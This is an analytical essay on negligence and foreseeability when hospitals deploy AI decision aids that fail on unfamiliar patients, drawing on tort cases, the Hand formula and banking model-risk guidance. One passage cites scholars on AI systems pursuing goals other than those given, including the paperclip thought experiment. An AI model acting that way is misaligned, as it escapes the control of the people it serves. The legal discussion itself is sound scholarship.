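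On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Air Force Times describes reports that the military used outdated intelligence about the site, which had once been part of a naval compound. Former officials blamed people and old data, not AI, and the reports do not establish that Maven selected the school.

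Old records are a different problem from a model that fails on new data, but they raise the same question about notice. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that in 2020 a government watchdog flagged long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database. A commander could not have learned from this warning that this building was a school. But the warning concerned the records his own forces were using, so it was closer to notice than a general remark that intelligence can be wrong. Under Strugar, the question would be whether the warning was alarming enough to require a fresh check of targets near civilian buildings.

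In international talks, states have so far said more about who is responsible than about what those people must know. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for negotiations on autonomous weapons, agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Their expert group had a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. A separate political declaration, endorsed by 52 states by 2024 but not legally binding, calls for military personnel who can make "context-informed judgments" about AI.

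American commanders may hear less about their mistakes. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian protection centre by about 90%, and the team that assesses civilian casualties at its Middle East command from ten people to one. Under Čelebići, a commander who receives fewer reports is less likely to have reason to know of a model's errors, but the 2009 reading of "should have known" would still require him to find another way to learn of them.

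## How specific a foreseeable harm must be in tort

The judges in Krnojelac required a warning of torture, not just of beatings, and negligence law has a similar rule about harm. The injured person must show that a reasonable defendant would have anticipated harm of the kind that happened, and the result often depends on how the court describes that harm. For example, a court could attribute a patient's death to an error by the hospital's patient alarm, which any hospital can foresee, or to the alarm missing that particular patient because of a quirk in the laboratory's software, which hardly any hospital could foresee.

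### Duty, breach and scope of liability

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes three stages at which American courts may consider foreseeability. In the first, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. Most state courts consider foreseeability at this stage, although they disagree about whether the risk, the injury or the person injured must be foreseeable. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to the later stages.

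A jury usually decides breach, meaning whether the defendant was careful enough. It considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable injuries were, and what precautions were available. At this stage the whole range of dangers matters, not just the one that caused the harm. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. The two friends were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

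Finally, the jury decides the scope of liability, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause. It asks whether the injury that happened is of the same general kind as the risks the defendant should have foreseen. To compare them, the jury must describe both the injury and the risks, and the facts alone do not determine how detailed either description should be.

A hospital's duty to its own patients is rarely in doubt, so Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, treats the use of decision aids in medicine mainly as a question of breach. But a patient whose hospital was clearly careless can still lose if the harm falls outside the scope of liability.

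### A harbour fire, a manhole and a bath of molten salt

In 1921 the English Court of Appeal held in Polemis that careless people must pay for all the direct consequences of their carelessness, even unforeseeable ones. Dock workers had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court found liability because some damage to the ship was foreseeable, even though the spark was not.

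The Privy Council in London rejected this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from Australia known as The Wagon Mound (No. 1) after the ship involved. The ship's crew had spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to floating waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators "did not know and could not reasonably be expected to have known" that furnace oil would burn on water. Even the wharf's owners had insisted at trial that the spill must have been petrol because it caught fire.

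The oil had also congealed on the wharf owners' slipways and interfered with their work. Under Polemis, this minor damage would have made the ship's operators liable for the fire as well. The Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire, because a defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, and fire damage is a different kind of damage from oil fouling a slipway.

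Two years later, the House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole unguarded, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded with a flame about 30 feet high. The eight-year-old fell in and was severely burned.

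The Scottish courts had ruled against the boy because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reversed the decision. Lord Reid said that the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had behaved in an unpredictable way. The workmen should have foreseen that a child might burn himself, and it did not matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". The boy would have won if he had spilled burning paraffin on himself, so it would be strange if he lost because the lamp blew up.

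Lord Reid did set a limit when discussing an earlier case in which a man carrying a tea urn through a shop spilled it on some children. If the ceiling had fallen on the urn, he said, the shop would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children out of the way, because the falling ceiling would have caused the injury rather than the shop's carelessness.

Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964) is hard to reconcile with Hughes. A factory worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a bath of molten salt at about 800°C. Nobody was splashed, but a minute or two later the heat released water from the cover as steam, which made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. Nobody in the industry had known that such covers could do this. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but held that the eruption was a different kind of accident, so the man lost. Yet a splash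 and an eruption both injure people by throwing hot liquid at them. If the judges had described the risk as "burns from the bath", the man would probably have won. Lord Pearce sat in both cases, and in Hughes he had warned against demanding too much precision about how an accident happens.

One possible distinction is that everybody knew a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but nobody knew the cover was dangerous when heated. A hospital whose model fails would compare the failure to the cover, and a patient would compare it to the lamp. Once scientists had explained the eruption, no factory could again argue that the danger was unknown. The patient's comparison has similarly become stronger as research on distribution shift has accumulated.

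### Palsgraf and the risk standard

In Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad (1928), a railway guard knocked a package out of a passenger's arms while helping him onto a train. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's conduct would endanger her. In dissent, Judge William Andrews argued that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote from the carelessness.

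Palsgraf is about whether a defendant could foresee who would be hurt, which is seldom a difficulty for a hospital. Selbst points out that a medical decision aid might injure the same patients a doctor might injure without one. Palsgraf could matter for someone more distant, such as a visitor hurt in a collision with staff running to answer a false alarm.

Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, has a more useful test. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old girl, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless only because she might have shot someone. An unloaded gun would have been just as heavy, so he is not liable for her broken toe.

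The test narrows the choice of descriptions but does not remove the problem, since someone could still say that the hunter had exposed the girl to "injury by a gun". The court has to ask why a reasonable person would have acted differently, and use that reason to describe the risk. In Hughes, the reason for guarding the manhole was that children might fall in or burn themselves, and the boy did both.

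### One death, three descriptions

Suppose the district hospital never tested its alarm on its own patients, and the alarm fails to sound for an 86-year-old woman with a serious infection, although her blood results are bad. At the teaching hospital where the developer trained the model, doctors ordered this blood test at night only for patients who worried them, so the model learned to treat a night-time order as a sign of danger and a morning order as reassuring. The district hospital's laboratory software records every order as a morning one. The wrong time lowers the woman's score to just below the alarm threshold, nobody checks on her for hours, and she dies.

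Her family and the hospital can describe this failure at three levels.

| What went wrong | Foreseeable to a reasonable hospital? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model erred | Always | Liability for every harmful error, or for none |
| The model erred on patients unlike its training population | Yes, if the hospital knew or could readily have learned of differences | Liability if reasonable care would have prevented the death |
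| The model erred on this patient because of the recorded order time | Almost never | No liability, even if the hospital tested nothing |

"The model erred" is too broad a description of the foreseeable harm to separate careful hospitals from careless ones. The alarm misses 20% of deteriorating patients even at the teaching hospital, so every buyer can foresee some errors, and the only sure way to prevent them all is not to use the alarm. If a court treats that foresight as enough for liability, a hospital that tested the alarm thoroughly on its own patients is as liable as one that did no testing. If the court instead decides that using the alarm was reasonable because it helps more patients than it harms, neither hospital is liable.

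The description based on the order time is too narrow. It conflicts with Hughes, where nobody had to foresee that paraffin would vaporise and explode. It would also give hospitals the strongest defence when their models fail in the most obscure ways. Doughty is the best authority for the narrow description, because the hospital can say it knew no more about the order times than the factory knew about its cover. But the hospital could have discovered the danger by running the alarm silently on its own patients and following them up. It would have seen that the alarm was missing too many of them, even if nobody could explain why.

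The middle description fits the risk standard best. A careful hospital tests a model locally because the model may fail on patients who differ, or whose records differ, from those in its training data. The woman died from a failure of that kind. Under this description, a hospital can still win, for example if it ran a reasonable test and the problem did not show up.

The hospital could still try to narrow the middle description by arguing that the only difference it could have foreseen was its patients' age, and that the order times had nothing to do with age. Whether this argument works depends on what the hospital should have done. If it should have tested the alarm on its own patients, the argument fails, because such a test guards against any local difference that causes missed cases. If its only mistake was not comparing the two hospitals' age ranges, the argument is much stronger, because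 that comparison would have revealed nothing about order times.

The family must also prove causation. Lord Reid said in Hughes that an injured person must show that the carelessness more probably than not caused the accident. Suppose the wrong order times reduce the alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, and a local test would have led the hospital to correct them. Out of 100 deteriorating patients, the alarm now misses 40, about 20 of whom it would have missed anyway. The chance that the wrong order times caused any one miss is therefore 20 in 40, or 50%, which is just too low because the chance must exceed 50%. If sensitivity falls to 50%, the chance is 30 in 50, or 60%, which is enough. With no other evidence, the family can succeed only if the shift has more than doubled the share of deteriorating patients the alarm misses.

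They may be able to do better by running the woman's records through the model again with the correct order time. If the alarm then sounds, they have good evidence that the wrong time caused the failure, although they must still show that an earlier response would have saved her. The narrow description therefore helps prove what caused the death, even though the hospital did not need to foresee the failure in that much detail.

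### Whether users can foresee a model's errors

Selbst distinguishes systems that imitate human abilities from decision aids that look for patterns people cannot see. Anyone can tell that a car's camera system has mistaken a bus for an empty road. But a doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from a decision aid may have no sound basis for accepting or rejecting it. She may find out it was wrong only when the patient comes to harm. If the aid recommends a personalised treatment, she may never find out, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

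When a diagnostic aid fails, the patient suffers the sort of injury that misdiagnosis usually causes, and the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how it came about. Selbst does not claim that existing law treats such harm as unforeseeable, but he worries that users may be unable to prevent the error however careful they are. Once using the aid at all is reasonable, he argues, courts have to choose between making users pay for every harmful error and making them pay for none. He expects courts to avoid strict liability, and many injured patients would then go without compensation.

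This argument is persuasive for the nurse on the ward, who sees only that the alarm is silent and cannot know that the order time has lowered the score. It is much weaker for the hospital. Selbst sets aside the decision to adopt the aid and assumes that it was reasonable, but the family is complaining about that very decision, because nobody tested the alarm locally. The hospital had months beforehand to find out whether such errors were common, and did not have to recognise this one as it happened.

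Selbst also allows that mysterious errors can become familiar. He describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals treated them faster. Researchers noticed this because they had built the model to be inspectable. He suggests that as users collect such cases, checking for them may become part of reasonable care. Distribution shift is already a familiar pattern, because a hospital can use it to identify where errors are likely to cluster, even though nobody can predict which patient will be affected next.

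A lawyer today cannot claim to be surprised when a language model invents a case, even if she could not have predicted which citation would be false. In Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer filed a brief in an American court citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that such fabrication is foreseeable, and more likely on unsettled legal questions, where a model has little training data to draw on. Their evidence is a mathematical model of a single component of a language model, and they acknowledge that real systems are far more complex. But the legal point does not depend on the mathematics, because American bar associations have told lawyers since 2024 to learn the limits of these tools before using them.

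Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the public should not have to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because people tend to assume that a system which sounds human will also fail in human ways, and because only its creators can test it thoroughly. Rane would judge each party by whether it acted responsibly on what it knew of the system's tendencies. A hospital falls between the public and the developer. It cannot examine the training process as the developer can, but it has clinical staff, patient records and outcome data that an ordinary consumer lacks.

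### When is a category too broad?

Several scholars think a foreseeable category of harm is enough. According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch argues that a court can find negligence as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category, and Gabriel Weil wants judges to ask whether the developer should have anticipated the general risk. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks ordinary malfunctions pose little difficulty because the damage they do is usually what anyone would expect. She thinks the harder cases involve systems that pursue goals other than the ones people gave them. In those cases, the result depends on how generally the court describes the risk. She favours a very general description because companies know about the problem and release their systems anyway.

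The obvious objection is that any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Lior mentions a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth, and infers that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a published thought experiment is enough, it is hard to think of an AI accident that would be unforeseeable, and the requirement would protect nobody from liability. Abungu cites a warning by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable. A hospital would struggle to plan around a rule that depended so much on the judge.

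A court can answer this objection by accepting only descriptions of the harm that would have helped the defendant choose a precaution before the accident. "This alarm may miss patients unlike those it was trained on" would qualify because it gives a hospital reason to compare the two populations and test the alarm on its own patients, whereas "AI can cause harm" is too general to suggest any precaution. The family would also have to name the test the hospital should have run and show what it would probably have found, not just say that the hospital should have been more careful. Foreseeability would then exclude fewer claims than under a narrow description, but breach and causation would still exclude many. Some cases would still be borderline, as Hughes and Doughty show.

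Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, raises the problem that foreseeing a general risk may support a duty of care but does not show how to divide the blame when several parties could have foreseen it. Both the developer and the district hospital could have foreseen that the alarm might fail on unfamiliar patients. The middle description helps a little because it focuses on what each of them knew. The developer could have discovered that its model relied on order times, and the hospital could have discovered that its order times were wrong. If neither told the other, a court might reasonably hold both responsible.

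### Unpredictability that developers chose

Abungu wants to relax the foreseeability requirement for people injured by autonomous AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Developers often say that such systems are too opaque and unpredictable for anyone to foresee their mistakes. Abungu replies that developers chose complex designs that perform better over simpler ones that people can understand, so they should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they built in.

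The proposal applies to claims against developers for personal injury, and only at the duty stage. Abungu imagines an agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies as a result. In states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts when deciding duty, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error. If the judge agreed, the case would end before a jury heard it. Abungu would have judges treat any injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding duty. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

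Abungu argues that even if opacity is a property of complex systems, using such a system is still a choice. For distribution shift, this answer is incomplete, because a simple formula on a sheet of paper can also fail when the patients change. At the district hospital, it would produce just as many false alarms if it had the same sensitivity and specificity. A simpler design might still have prevented the woman's death, because if the formula had listed the time of the order as an input, somebody at the hospital might have realised that the hospital's own times were wrong.

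The argument does not extend directly to deployers. A hospital that buys an alarm did not choose the alarm's architecture, and may have had no transparent alternative that worked as well. The argument does extend to hospitals that build their own models. Relaxing the duty requirement would make little difference to hospitals, since they already owe their patients a duty of care.

But deployers make other choices that create uncertainty. A hospital can buy an opaque model when a transparent one would do, use it on patients the developer never intended it for, or skip the local test. The principle behind Abungu's argument, that people should not benefit from uncertainty they created, also applies to these choices. A hospital that decided not to test its alarm can hardly excuse itself by saying it didn't know how the alarm would perform.

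Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence. The law covers hospitals as well as developers, but defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Abungu also points out that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made a claim hard to prove, which may be more useful against deployers. If the district hospital kept no record of the data its alarm received, the woman's family could not rerun the alarm on her case with the correct order time. A court could then require the hospital to prove that the alarm would have stayed silent anyway.

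## How much inquiry reasonable care requires

To win, the family of the woman who died must show that the district hospital ought to have tested its alarm. The legal starting point in America is section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), which distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." Only a person who "should know" a fact owes someone else a duty to use reasonable diligence to find it out.

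### A landlord and her tenants' dog

The difference decided a Montana case about a dog bite. A tenant's dog bit a girl in the garden next door, and less than three months later it bit her younger sister. The family sued the landlord, who visited the house two or three times a month. Nobody had told her about the first bite, and the tenant's dogs were affectionate with her. The family argued that she should have known the dogs were vicious. In *Knapton Ex Rel. E.K. v. Monk*, Justice Rice (2015) rejected that standard because a landlord is liable for tenants' activities only if she knew or had reason to know of the danger. The landlord had no duty to ask, so the family lost the case.

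Under the Restatement, a person has "reason to know" a fact only if their information would lead a reasonable person to infer it, or to consider it so probable that they would act as if it were true. In Strugar, information that justified further inquiry was enough, and some American courts also accept less than the Restatement requires. In *Zdunek v. Thomas*, a Wisconsin court held that someone who has been put on inquiry, and has the means of finding out at hand, is "chargeable with all the facts" that a proper inquiry would have shown. Nurses' vague complaints about the alarm may not make it highly probable that most alarms are false, but they are a reason to check the alarm log. Under the Wisconsin rule, the hospital would count as knowing what the log showed, even if no one had checked it.

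The Restatement applies both phrases to existing facts, such as the mismatch between the two hospitals' patients. A virus that appears two years later is a matter of foreseeability instead.

A hospital owes its patients a duty of care, so it is in a weaker position than the landlord. It can be liable for what it should have known, and the dispute is about how much diligence was reasonable.

### What a careful person could have known at the time

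An honest effort can still fall short of reasonable care. In Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. Over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The stack ignited and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgment and should not suffer for lacking "the highest order of intelligence", but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. The same argument would fail for a hospital manager who sincerely believed that test results from one hospital always hold at another.

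Courts, however, judge conduct by what was knowable when it happened. The leading English case is Roe v Minister of Health (1954). In 1947, spinal anaesthetics left two men paralysed after minor operations at the same hospital. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody published a warning about this danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal ruled against the men, and Lord Justice Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that made the same mistake in 1954 would be negligent.

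Publishing a finding does not immediately change the standard of care. In Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital (1953), the court held that an anaesthetist was not negligent for failing to read a warning that appeared in the Lancet six months before the operation. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, similarly thinks that a reasonable AI modeller must know the commonly used techniques but need not adopt new research that is not yet established in practice.

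The general danger of distribution shift has been known for some time. Kelly and colleagues warned clinicians about it in 2019, and Finlayson and colleagues gave hospitals a checklist in 2021. A hospital that buys an alarm in 2026 can hardly claim that nobody knew models can fail on patients unlike those they were trained on. It could more plausibly claim that it did not know how to estimate accuracy without labels, because the methods for doing so are recent and still make large errors.

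The law can expect more of those with special skill. Under the Restatement, "reason to know" normally depends on what a reasonably intelligent person would conclude from the information, but someone of superior intelligence must meet a correspondingly higher standard. If a supplier's information sheet mentions that all the training records came from one laboratory system, a purchasing manager might not see the risk, but people in a hospital's own machine-learning group would. Hiring experts therefore brings a hospital some extra burden, but it also makes the ordinary standard easier to meet, and hospitals without experts must still meet that standard.

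### When a whole trade falls short

In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. A government weather station was broadcasting forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. According to Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*, the captains' own radios were broken, the company supplied none, and it was not customary in the trade to fit them.

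In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade commonly do, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. The owner had missed a warning because it had not arranged to receive any, and this made it liable, whereas a colonel in the same position would not have been liable under the Čelebići test.

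Whether a precaution is "available" matters as much as whether it is "new". Radios were ordinary devices by 1928, and the forecasts were free. Local validation is closer to the radio than to cutting-edge research, since it needs only the hospital's own records, staff who can label them and some statistics.

Courts defer more to custom when they judge professionals. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a psychiatric patient broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraints. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

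Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) limited this rule. The House of Lords held that the supporting experts' opinion must have a logical basis and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. It expected judges to reject a body of medical opinion only rarely, and it did not reject the opinion in that case.

An American court went further in Helling v. Carey (1974). A 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her doctors had followed the standard practice among eye specialists, who did not routinely test patients under 40 because the disease is very rare at that age. The Supreme Court of Washington still held them negligent, since the test was cheap, simple and harmless. Most other American courts have not followed the decision and still look to medical custom.

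A hospital probably could not use the Bolam rule to defend a decision not to test its alarm. The rule protects professional judgment, and a manager who skips a test to save money is not exercising medical skill. Bolam is more likely to apply if a committee of doctors made the decision, but under Bolitho they would have to show that they had weighed what a local test might find against its cost.

Choi thinks a customary standard may suit AI developers, because practices are changing fast and experts disagree about which are best. Developers would have to testify about what their field does, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. The weakness of this proposal is that customs in a young trade may reflect what was cheap or convenient. In hospitals, however, it is no longer clearly customary to use an alarm without testing it. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82%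 of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, although the survey does not show how thorough the evaluations were.

### The Hand formula

Custom and the state of knowledge do not determine how much a particular deployer should spend on finding out, but Hand proposed a way to think about this in another barge case. In January 1944 a line of barges broke loose in New York Harbor, and one, the Anna C, struck a tanker's propeller, which made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour.

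The barge's owner sued the companies whose employees had let the barges drift. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced the damages because the attendant should have been there. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

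B < P × L.

Suppose a large hospital is deciding whether to validate an alarm locally. Testing costs $60,000. There is a 20% chance that the alarm has a serious local shortfall, which would cause 5 more injuries a year than a sound alarm, each costing $400,000. Testing catches 80% of such shortfalls, and the hospital fixes any it finds. Without a test, the hospital would discover a shortfall after a year. A clinic with one-hundredth of the patients is considering the same alarm and the same test.

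| | Large hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Extra injuries in a year if there is a shortfall | 5 | 0.05 |
| Cost of those injuries | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost, at a 20% chance | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected saving from a test that catches 80% | $320,000 | $3,200 |
| Cost of the test | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The hospital should test, but the clinic need not. The test does not catch every shortfall, so each should compare the test's cost with the expected loss it prevents, not with all of P × L.

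All these figures are invented, and a real hospital would not know the 20% in advance. It may not need to, because the test is worth $60,000 to the large hospital as long as the chance of a shortfall exceeds 3.75%. Given how often Rockenschaub and colleagues saw models lose performance on a new database, a hospital would need a reason to assume a lower chance.

The same arithmetic applies to each further step of an inquiry. Suppose comparing the developer's description with local records costs $1,000 and catches 40% of shortfalls. The comparison saves the clinic an expected $1,600, so even the clinic should do it. At the large hospital, the full test then catches only another 40% of shortfalls, but this is worth $160,000, which still easily justifies the test's cost.

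Hand did no calculation. He used algebra to make the idea clearer, and held only that it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours in daylight, in a crowded harbour in wartime. He also recognised a limit, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Juries do not usually receive figures like those in the table, and people reasonably object to pricing injuries at all. But someone who rejects the prices still has to decide which precautions are worth taking, and the formula at least shows which facts that decision depends on.

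The formula also includes losses to other people. The farmer in Vaughan had insured his stock, so taking the chance may have made sense for him, but not once his neighbour's cottages were included. Similarly, a hospital cannot leave an injury out of the calculation just because its insurer would pay.

### Clinics that cannot afford to test

The clinic is short of labelled cases as well as money. A test needs as many cases there as at the large hospital, so if the hospital collects enough in three months, the clinic needs 25 years.

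A formula that compares the cost of a test with the total harm it prevents can require a large hospital to test an alarm but excuse a small clinic, because the clinic can do little harm in total. The clinic's patients could fairly complain about this. Each of them runs the same risk of injury from a faulty alarm as a patient at the hospital, but only the hospital's patients are protected by a test.

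Two Pennsylvania cases reprinted by Open Casebook suggest what the law might expect instead. In Smith v. Sneller (1942), an almost completely blind salesman fell into a trench in a pavement. The court ruled against him because he was walking without a cane, guide dog or companion. In Davis v. Feinstein, a blind man who had used his cane properly fell into an open cellar. The court explained that he had to make a reasonable effort to compensate for his blindness, but did not have to discover everything a sighted person would have seen. Both cases concerned the injured man's care for his own safety, but the argument for compensating is at least as strong when other people bear the risk.

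Pooling is the most promising way for clinics to compensate. If 100 clinics share one $60,000 test, each pays $600 for an expected saving of up to $3,200. On these figures, 19 clinics are enough to make the test worthwhile. The saving is smaller in practice, because a pooled test can miss a fault specific to one clinic, such as a wrongly recorded order time. If only half of all shortfalls are common to the whole group, each clinic saves about $1,600, which is still more than its $600 share.

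A clinic could also reasonably rely on a test that another site has already done, to the extent that the two sites have similar patients, equipment and record-keeping and run the same trained copy of the model. For a rural clinic, the most useful result may come from a neighbouring clinic with the same records system, and a phone call may be enough to get it.

If none of this is possible, the clinic has to decide whether to use the alarm at all. A faulty alarm can be worse than none, because nurses may take its silence to mean that a patient is safe. With a 20% chance of 5 extra injuries a year, an untested alarm causes 1 extra injury a year on average in a population the size of the large hospital's. So it is better than no alarm only if a sound one would prevent more than 1 injury a year in that population. If the evidence for that benefit is weak, a clinic may be careless to switch the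 alarm on, even if it was reasonable to skip the test.

### Relying on the vendor or the regulator

A hospital can reasonably rely on the vendor's testing for facts that only the vendor could know, such as whether the alarm's software calculates its scores correctly. Hospitals rely on drug trials in the same way, without repeating them. But a hospital has less reason to rely on the vendor for the alarm's local accuracy, because the alarm's input depends on how each hospital records test results, whereas a pill's chemistry is the same everywhere.

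An American case shows that an assurance may be weak evidence of reasonable care. A company leased a crane to a church, whose building superintendent used it to lift two workers in a basket. He had attached the basket wrongly, and it fell about 35 feet. The company argued that it had no reason to know he was inexperienced, since he had said he felt qualified, he had used cranes twice before without incident, and the lease required an experienced operator. Justice Meschke (1986), in *Barsness v. General Diesel & Equipment Co*, sent the case to a jury, which could have drawn a different conclusion from the same facts. A hospital would have much the same defence if it relied on a vendor's confidence, two months without incident and a clause in the contract.

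The crane's manual had also warned users not to lift people. The court treated this as evidence in the company's favour, but not as decisive. If a vendor's manual tells hospitals to validate the alarm locally, the warning similarly helps the vendor. It also weakens the hospital's position, because the hospital can no longer say it wasn't warned. A contract may require the vendor to reimburse the hospital, but it does not stop an injured patient from suing the hospital.

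Clearance by a regulator is better evidence because the regulator has no stake in the sale, but it is not a complete defence. Under the Restatement (Second), someone who complies with a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Choi expects compliance with AI standards to be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many claims over medical devices that have passed the strictest federal review, but those claims were against a manufacturer over a device's design and labelling, not against a hospital over where it chose to use the device.

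How much clearance helps the hospital should depend on what the regulator examined. If it reviewed results from hospitals with similar patients, the hospital has a good argument that more testing was unnecessary. If every test site was a large teaching hospital, the clearance provides no further evidence of how well the system works at the district hospital.

### Model validation in banking

Banks have long used models built by others, for example to decide who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, applied "as appropriate" to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued the same text, telling banks to "validate their own use of vendor products" (OCC, 2011).

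The instructions closely fit the problem of distribution shift. Banks were to find out what data the vendor had used and assess how well it represented their own situation. They were to ask for test results and the conditions in which the model might be unreliable, and compare its predictions with their own outcomes. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with alternatives. If there was too little data to test the model properly, senior managers were to be fully aware of its limitations when they used it to make decisions.

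In April 2026 the agencies replaced this text with a softer one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, still calls the validation of vendor products "an important element", whether the bank or an outside party does it, and still recommends understanding the development data. But the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

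The emphasis on large banks resembles the result of the Hand formula, but small banks still face scrutiny. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026) covered these in a framework for its examiners, which Newsroom America reported on 4 November. The OCC suggests stronger controls and more independent validation when a failure could have more serious consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A basic program that can start payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

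Bank guidance is useful evidence for an injured patient, even though it does not set the standard of care for hospitals and the agencies wrote it largely to protect banks from financial loss. For fifteen years, regulators asked banks to validate models whose code the banks could not see, so a hospital cannot easily claim that a user is unable to do this. The law also has more reason to press hospitals, because a bank that skips validation risks its own money first, whereas a hospital that skips it puts its patients at risk of injury. The hospital's best reply is that its task is harder, since it may have to review charts by hand to learn which patients deteriorated, while a bank's records show whether a borrower repaid.

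### Arguments for a lighter duty

One argument for asking less of deployers is that developers can learn about distribution shift more cheaply. If 1,000 hospitals each spend $60,000 testing an alarm, the total is $60 million, much of it spent finding the same faults. A developer could test the alarm at 30 varied sites for far less.

This is a good reason to demand more from developers, but their tests cannot fully replace local ones. A study of 30 sites can show how often the alarm falls short, but not whether it falls short at another site. Such a study can still reduce what hospitals have to do. If the developer showed convincingly that only 2% of sites had a serious shortfall, the large hospital's expected saving from the $60,000 test would drop to $32,000, and reasonable care would no longer require the test. A hospital that knew it differed from all 30 sites could not use the 2% figure.

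Heavy duties may also deter hospitals from using systems that would save lives. Regulators share this worry, and Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI in banking.

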